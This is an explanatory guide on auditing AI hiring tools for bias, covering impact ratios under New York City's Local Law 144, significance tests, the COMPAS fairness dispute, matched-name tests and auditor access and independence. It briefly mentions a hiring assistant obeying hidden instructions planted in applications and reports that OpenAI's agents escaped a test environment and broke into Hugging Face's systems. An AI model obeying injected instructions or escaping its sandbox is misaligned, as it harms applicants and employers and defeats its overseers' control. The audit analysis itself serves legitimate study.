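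Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

The employer should likewise look at each kind of application separately, because an assistant that handled all 4,980 ordinary applications correctly but obeyed the hidden instructions in the other 20 would still have an overall success rate of 99.6%.

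## Bias audits that compare outcomes between groups

Suppose 4,000 of the year's 5,000 applicants in the hiring example belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, and the assistant selects 800 from group A and 150 from group B for an interview. A bias audit of outcomes compares the results for the two groups.

Since July 5, 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes it as the first such requirement anywhere.

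### The calculation

The auditor counts how many people in each category applied and how many the tool selected. Two divisions follow:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a category's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected category

The hiring assistant selects 800 of the 4,000 people in group A (20%) and 150 of the 1,000 in group B (15%). Group A's impact ratio is 1 by definition, and group B's is 15/20 = 0.75.

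The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations can reveal a gap that the other comparisons miss. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 10 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 10 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 20%, and so do white and Black applicants. But the tool selects Black women a third as often as Black men.

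Some tools only give scores, and a recruiter decides how high a score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor compares each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a gap among the top candidates. If group A has 4,000 applicants, group B has 1,000, and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 950 applicants, 800 of them could be from group A and 150 from group B. The interview rates would then be 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75.

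The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the supplier or have a financial interest in either. The audit has to use records of real applicants if there are enough, and it can pool records from several employers. The employer must then publish a summary on its website with the numbers of applicants, the rates, the ratios and the source of the data. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

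### No pass mark

The impact ratio comes from older federal guidelines for employers. Their four-fifths rule is the 80% standard from the earlier example of two hiring tools. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that the selection method puts the group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

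New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the result and meets the law's other requirements, although it could still face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. A supplier that advertises a completed audit has therefore shown only that somebody calculated the ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe an auditor that nevertheless declared tools to have "passed", even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which the same auditor had failed a tool.

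The hiring assistant's selection-rate ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths threshold, but ten more selections from group B would raise it to exactly 0.8. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. The assistant rejects 80% of group A and 85% of group B, a ratio of 0.94, which makes the disparity look much smaller even though the decisions are the same.

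### Reading the ratio with a significance test

The usual test for whether chance could explain a result divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a z above about 2 counts as statistically significant, because a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

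For the hiring assistant, z is 0.05/0.0139, or about 3.6. If group B had 40 applicants and the assistant selected six of them, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be about 0.8. The third row of the table adds a supplier that pools the records of many employers. Its tool selected 20% of the 200,000 applicants in group A.

| Group B applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | z | Chance of such a gap from a neutral tool | 95% range for the ratio |
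|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 0.03% | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 43% | 0.36 to 1.57 |
| 50,000 | 9,750 | 0.975 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The first two rows look alike by ratio alone, but in the second row, one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.875, above the four-fifths line. The range for that row also includes a ratio of 0.36, so forty applicants are too few to tell whether the assistant is fair to group B.

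The gap in the third row is almost certainly real but is only half a percentage point, so someone who looked only at z would worry too much about it. In the first row, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, but the range for the ratio still extends above 0.8. The employer can therefore be confident that the assistant selects group B less often, but not that the long-run ratio is below four-fifths.

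The city's rules don't require a significance test, but their worked example shows why one would help. In the example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below four-fifths, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Comparing every category with the one that has the highest selection rate also lowers the ratios, because which category has the highest rate is partly due to chance.

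The rules instead let the auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must explain the omission and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The group of 40 in the second row is 1% of all applicants, so the auditor could leave its ratio out of the summary. In the audits examined for *Null Compliance*, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

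In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that the city should drop the 2% rule because it excludes groups the law is meant to protect. Their company, Eticas, sells auditing software. Dropping the rule would produce more ratios like the one in the second row, which are easy to misread. A minimum number of applicants would make more sense than a minimum share. Two percent of the supplier's 250,000 applicants is 5,000 people, which is more than enough for a reliable ratio. For smaller groups, auditors could publish the range alongside the ratio.

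### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

To show how much this could matter, they calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group:

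selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose 500 more people applied to the employer without stating their group. Group B's true selection rate could be from 10% (150/1,500) to 43% (650/1,500). If group A's rate stays at 20%, the impact ratio lies between 0.5 and 2.2.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That assumption may be too generous, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

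The employer could easily narrow the range because it knows how many of the 500 unknown applicants the assistant selected. The upper limit of 43% assumes that the assistant selected all of them. If the assistant selected 90, group B's rate must be between 150/1,410 = 11% and 240/1,090 = 22%, so the ratio must be between about 0.53 and 1.10. The city's rules don't require employers to publish the number selected.

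### Where a gap comes from

Even a large, significant gap doesn't show that the assistant scores similar people differently. Suppose the employer has two kinds of job:

| | Group A applied | Group A selected | Group B applied | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 250 | 75 (30%) |
| Engineering | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 750 | 75 (10%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

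Within each kind of job, the two groups have the same selection rate. The ratio is 0.75 only because more of group B applied for engineering, where competition is tougher. The employer might still want to find out why so few people from group B apply for sales, but changing the scoring wouldn't help.

Pooling one employer's records with those of 20 others can also hide that employer's poor ratio, and employers often set different cut-off scores on the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type of job in 62% of the audits, so a reader of those audits couldn't have checked for either problem.

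### What equal selection rates leave out

Equal selection rates don't show that a tool is accurate, or that it is equally accurate for every group. A lottery that selected 19% of each group would have an impact ratio of about 1, but it would be useless for hiring.

Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified for the job, and a new version of the assistant selects 20% of each. Of the 800 people it selects from group A, 640 are qualified. It can't interpret group B's CVs, so it picks from them at random, and only 50 of the 200 people it selects are qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but the assistant rejects 36% of the qualified people in group A and 80% of those in group B.

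The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied. In the original example, suppose 300 of the 850 people that the assistant rejected from group B had heard that it was unfair and stayed away. The assistant would still select the same 150 people, but from 700 applicants instead of 1,000. Losing those applicants would raise group B's selection rate from 15% to 21%, the highest of any group, and so improve the audit result.

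Hiring outcomes also depend on what happens before and after the tool's decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that an audit of a model may show who received a high ranking, but not who got an offer or accepted it. If the employer's interviewers favour group A, hiring will be unfair even if the tool is fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

An employer that wants equal accuracy across groups has to choose a measure of accuracy, because it usually can't have equality on every measure. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

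In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

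Both sides had the arithmetic broadly right, but they were measuring different things. ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe's defence relied on a property close to calibration. A tool is calibrated between groups if people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. A calibrated tool can still have very unequal error rates, as an invented example shows. Each group has 1,000 defendants, but the base rate, the share who reoffend, is 50% in one and 30% in the other.

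| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Share of these who reoffend | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Share of these who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

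In both groups, people rated high risk have a 60% chance of reoffending, and people rated low risk have a 20% chance. But people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk if they are in group 1. More people in group 1 reoffend, so a calibrated tool has to rate more of them as high risk. Four in ten of those ratings are wrong, and because group 1 has fewer people who don't reoffend, the errors affect a larger share of them.

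The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. For group 1, the equation gives an FPR of 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the equation implies that their false positive rates differ.

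Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for tools that give a range of scores. A calibrated tool can't give the same average score to reoffenders in both groups and also do so for non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. A better tool could make the errors smaller but couldn't remove this conflict.

The same thing happens in hiring. Suppose 20% of group A and 15% of group B are qualified, and the assistant selects 80% of the qualified people in each group. Suppose also that 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. By both measures it treats the groups equally, and it selects 800 people from group A and 150 from group B, as in the original example. Yet it selects 5% of the unqualified people in group A and 3.5% of those in group B, and the impact ratio is 0.75. To raise group B's selection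 rate to 20%, it would have to select 50 more people, of whom at most 30 would be qualified.

That doesn't settle whether 0.75 is acceptable, because the base rates may be wrong. Court records show who was caught, which depends on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. If the employer counts people as qualified when their managers rate them highly, and the managers underrate group B, the 15% partly reflects their bias, and a calibrated assistant would reproduce it.

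The employer also can't calculate most of these error rates from its own records, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. This is one reason auditors also use matched-case tests, which use pairs of nearly identical applications.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires employers to disclose, and the study confirmed only 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, it confirmed only 14 reports and 12 notices.

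These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. If two employers use the same software, only one that gives the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't cover them. Outsiders can't check such answers, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

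The published results are also likely to be more favourable than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a legal incentive to withhold a poor ratio because it could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Even at $1,500 a day, the fines for a full year would total $547,500.

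Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the apparent difference from nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit that covers every category reports 23 ratios, so if nine in every 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also collected audits for a year longer.

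About 16% of the audit reports used test data in place of real records. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in others the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. These audits don't measure how the tool treats real applicants. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

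The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which itself conducts bias audits.

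Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in court. But the count doesn't include any employer that should have published an audit and didn't, because all 32 companies had published something.

The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because a broken hotline would also keep evidence from reaching the department. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

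Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, says the department has a larger budget, a new team of data analysts and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

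### Federal law, Colorado and Workday

An impact ratio has legal force mainly through the doctrine of disparate impact. Under the Civil Rights Act, a hiring practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend the harm. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, summarizes the legal test for any screening method as whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows considers the doctrine one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

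The federal government now opposes the disparate impact doctrine. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the doctrine, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

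The opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and isn't a court ruling, and workers can still sue under federal or state law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.75 can't lower the passing score for group B, because federal law has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. It can instead check whether each thing the assistant scores is necessary for the job and remove anything that isn't.

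New York City's audits also depend on federal categories, because the city law takes its list of races and sexes from a workforce report that large employers must file with the EEOC each year. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to end that requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city may therefore need to write its own list.

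Colorado had planned to go further than New York. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, including hiring. The state postponed the act, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before the requirement took effect.

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a supplier of hiring software can be held responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and has argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the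 age claim, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

Local Law 144 would not have helped Mobley much with either issue. It puts its duties on employers, even though most of them rent their software from a supplier, and its audits don't cover age.

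## Bias audits that use matched cases and case review

An impact ratio compares two groups of applicants who may differ in experience, the jobs they want and many other ways. A matched-case test removes those differences by giving the hiring assistant the same application twice, changing only a sign of group membership. Researchers have long tested human employers this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

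### Four pairs

The employer could start from last year's applications. It makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and removes other clues such as pronouns or membership of a women's chess club. It then runs the versions separately, so that the assistant never sees them side by side, and calculates two numbers:

flip rate = pairs whose decision changes ÷ all pairs

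average score movement = sum of the score differences, ignoring plus and minus signs ÷ all pairs

Suppose the assistant invites anyone who scores 70 or more:

| Application | Score with a man's name | Score with a woman's name | What the woman's name changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering 1 | 74 | 66 | Interview becomes rejection |
| Sales 1 | 66 | 74 | Rejection becomes interview |
| Engineering 2 | 88 | 87 | Nothing, both get an interview |
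| Sales 2 | 51 | 52 | Nothing, both are rejected |

The average score is 69.75 for both sexes, and each sex gets two interviews, so the impact ratio is 1. But the flip rate is 50% and the average movement is 4.5 points, because the assistant marks women down in engineering and men down in sales. Each error causes someone to lose an interview, but the two cancel out in the average score.

With more pairs, the employer can also learn from the direction of the flips. Suppose 20 decisions in 1,000 pairs flip, 15 against the woman and five against the man. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. An even split doesn't rule out bias, as the table shows, so the employer should repeat the count for each kind of job.

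A language model can score identical text differently from one run to the next, so some decisions flip for reasons unrelated to the name. To measure how often this happens, the employer also needs to run one version of each application twice. If 15 decisions in 1,000 change when the application stays the same, 20 flips in 1,000 when the name changes are weak evidence that the name matters.

### AgentFairBench

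In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built a public matched-case test for hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 48 profiles, 24 of them for hiring, with no clue to the person's identity. They then gave each profile six names in turn, each signalling a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In June and August 2026 they collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They also varied the instructions, asking the models to decide directly, reason step by step, imagine a panel discussion or say whether they wanted more information.

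Run-to-run noise was large, with Haiku's score changing about two-thirds of the time when a request was repeated. Noise alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest of six results larger, on average, than the gap between two. Two dice, for example, differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores with normally distributed noise, the expected ratio of the two gaps is 2.25. An early draft of the study compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups with the gap between two identical runs, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, although chance explained nearly all of it.

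The revised study compares six groups with six noisy runs. To check whether the same groups consistently score higher, it also shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled averages differ as much as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations of model, field and instruction showed a consistent order after a correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. In one of them, Sonnet advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77.

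The effect is small, and each group had only five names, so a model's reaction to one or two names could look like a reaction to the group. The hiring test had only a 66% chance of detecting effects about half as large as the run-to-run noise, so when it found no bias, that is stronger evidence against large biases than against moderate ones.

Each decision in the benchmark is a single reply, and the model receives no further information even if its reply requests some. Despite its name, the benchmark therefore doesn't test agents carrying out tasks. It could not detect, for example, a hiring assistant that searches the web for only some applicants.

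*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 36 of the same profiles with more names and five newer models, making 40,726 requests in total. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference in the same direction as in AgentFairBench but too small to count as a finding.

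### What a name carries

A name can suggest more than race or sex. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what the names in their study suggested. The volunteers read Black names as lower-class in 56% of ratings and white names in none, and they took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. They weren't asked about age, but Dorothy sounds older than Madison. A difference in how a system treats two names could therefore be a reaction to class, origin or age. An engineer looking for the cause needs to know which, even though it makes little difference to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name.

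The result of an audit can depend on which sign of group membership it uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signs, including dialect and explicit statements. In 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, an audit that used only one sign would have differed from the majority result on which group the model favoured.

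The wording of a résumé can affect a model's output as much as the name on it. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%. But those versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic". In a separate experiment with 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns did so in four. Where the name and title had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

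Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of an auditor's question affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which a preference for white over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails depended on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran found a shift of 0.01 points after rewording their instructions when they compared Black and white names on the same applications. Their first comparison had shown a shift of 0.32 points, but the names in it were attached to different applications. The order of candidates in a list had a more lasting effect, at least as large as that of any demographic group, so auditors who ask for rankings should shuffle the order.

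The flip rate on invented applications can also differ from the rate among the employer's real applicants. Flips happen mostly near the cut-off, so test designers include many borderline cases to find them. Suppose 20% of borderline decisions flip and no others do. A test set like the AgentFairBench hiring profiles, where ten of 24 are borderline, would have a flip rate of about 8%. If only a tenth of the employer's applicants are borderline, the real rate would be 2%.

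Artificial tests can also understate bias. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. If the assistant writes summaries for recruiters, auditors should compare the summaries too. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that names mainly affected the evaluation of the applicant in a summary, and that serious effects were rare enough for a small study to miss.

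### Checking every past decision

Auditors can avoid invented applicants by running the test on every decision a system has made. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes replacing each applicant's sex, race and age group with the values of the advantaged group and scoring the record again:

shift = original score − score with the replaced values

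If a rejection turns into an interview, the original decision harmed the applicant.

Barach had no access to commercial hiring software and instead trained simple classifiers on two public datasets, American census records and the COMPAS data. In the census data, earning more than $50,000 stood in for getting an interview. Of 14,653 census decisions, 8.0% changed, but only 0.9% were harmful rejections. Of 1,584 COMPAS decisions, 2.7% changed, and nearly all of those changes were harmful.

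The census result doesn't fit the method as described. The other 7.1% of decisions went from acceptance to rejection, and men's scores fell by an average of 7.5 points, even though assigning a man the male value should change nothing. The replaced values may have been closer to those of an average person. If so, the study probably undercounted harmful rejections.

Barach also reports that reviewers who start with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmed people in the first 5% of cases, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group. But the calculation that produces the shift already shows which rejections would become acceptances, so a reviewer could check only those 0.9% and find all the harmed people.

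Reversing every decision that had changed gave the most useful result. In the census data, this raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below four-fifths. The rest of the gap came through education and working hours, which also differ between the sexes. Matched-case tests also miss gaps that arise through such factors. If the hiring assistant deducts ten points for a career break, both versions of an application lose ten points and the decision doesn't change, even if women in the applicant pool have far more breaks. The impact ratio would show the resulting gap in selection rates, so the employer needs both kinds of audit.

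### What the score was trained to predict

A system can be biased because of what it is designed to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The program predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and less money was spent on Black patients with the same needs because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

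A matched-case test would probably have missed this bias, because it was in the spending records rather than in patients' names. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have missed it too, since the program could predict costs well and still underestimate need. To find it, someone had to ask what the score meant and compare it with a direct measure of health.

The employer should also ask its supplier what the assistant learned to predict. If it learned to predict which applicants recruiters invited in the past, a high score means that an applicant resembles the people they invited. If it learned to predict who stays for two years, it may give lower scores to a group whose members leave because managers treat them badly.

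### Reading cases and talking to people

A flip rate doesn't show why a decision changed, so a reviewer should read the flipped cases. In Barach's example, a rejected applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with the replaced values. The explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to the applicant's sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 of the 38.2 points, because the explanation comes from a simplified copy of the classifier. A reviewer should treat such a list as a starting point for further investigation.

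Specialists can find faults in the test itself that running the models more often would not reveal. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to review the profiles. The clinician objected to three triage cases labelled as a clear "no", because triage determines who is treated first and doesn't turn anyone away.

Interviews with affected people can identify details that the auditor hadn't thought to vary. An applicant might say she leaves out her graduation year to hide her age, and that the assistant seems to reject her every time. The auditor can then build matched pairs of applications with and without the year. A few interviews can't show how common the problem is, and people who have lost out may misjudge the reason, but the auditor can use the matched pairs to check both the frequency and the cause. The employer should also interview people who gave up halfway through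 an application, since they don't appear in its records of decisions.

### Which gaps people want investigated

Auditors have hundreds of possible biases to examine, so Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked the public where to start. They first used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write everyday choices based on a survey of how Americans spend their time. The model then played 20 characters from each group, defined by race, gender or political views, and chose between two actions for each character. Unlike in a hiring test, the model acts as a member of the group instead of judging one.

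The search produced 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. These cases don't show how common such gaps are, because the program rewrote scenarios up to three times when it found no significant gap. Two other models, from Google and Alibaba, put the groups in largely the same order in more than 90% of the 306 cases the researchers repeated.

In the second stage, 500 American adults compared those 306 cases in pairs, making 8,010 choices about which case deserved review more. The size of a gap was only weakly correlated with its priority, at 0.26 for political views, 0.06 for gender and 0.04 for race. One reason may be that every case already had a sizeable gap, which left less variation to respond to. People gave more weight to high stakes and to cases where every character in a group made the same choice.

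The resulting order is a rough guide at best. When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some also dismissed a gap because it matched their own stereotypes. One participant objected to a scenario in which fathers called caregivers more often than mothers did, saying that women are more attentive to children. Cases about gender received the lowest priority, although some had extreme gaps. In one case, ranked 276th of 306, every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Auditors could use public rankings to find concerns they had overlooked, but a low rank is a poor reason to ignore a case.

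### What different kinds of access allow

What an auditor can establish depends on what the audited company hands over:

| Access | What an auditor of the hiring assistant can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a name changes the score or decision in test cases | Results for real applicants, and whether the answers come from the system in use |
| Records of applicants and decisions | Impact ratios, and how many real decisions flip | Why the system scores as it does |
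| Training data and documents | What the score was trained to predict | How the finished model behaves |
| The model's internals | Which internal signals affect a score, and some falsified answers | What to do about a gap |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the internals to being able to inspect its parts as well. Training data alone isn't enough, because the same data can produce models that behave very differently. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress that queries alone leave much hidden. Access to the internals lets auditors attack a model more effectively, and documents help them choose what to test.

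In one of the experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) had an auditing program estimate the gap between two groups' average results for 1,650 small classifiers. Collecting more answers from the classifiers reduced the program's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the program was large enough to use them, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the answers.

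In another experiment, a dishonest developer gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. Cen and Alur had treated query results as accurate evidence of how a system behaves in practice, but a company could falsify them. An auditor who saw only the final decisions did no better than chance at spotting the false answers, however many answers the auditor collected. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

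These classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a hiring assistant. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detectors on four large language models. With full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch a kind of deception they haven't seen before.

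### When the audited company pays

Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if it doesn't, but many people use "third-party" for both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the audited company pays for most so-called third-party audits of algorithms. It gives its highest independence grade to an auditor whom someone other than the company appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access.

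*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards against conflicts of interest. The fee should not depend on the result, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Auditors should disclose their other ties in a public register, and staff should wait before moving between auditor and client. These rules remove the most obvious rewards for a favourable report, but an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to please the client. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

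Who controls an audit's questions matters as much as who pays for it. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under those terms, even an auditor with no financial ties could have missed something important.

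The employer in the hiring example will probably have to pay for its own audit. Before the first test, it can agree in writing that the auditor chooses the cases, sees the records of past decisions and publishes the result whatever it is. The supplier should record which version of the assistant answered each query. If the auditor uses an AI model to review the cases, it should be a different model from the one the assistant uses, because a reviewer using the same model would probably overlook the same faults as the assistant.

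## When to combine numbers with qualitative judgment

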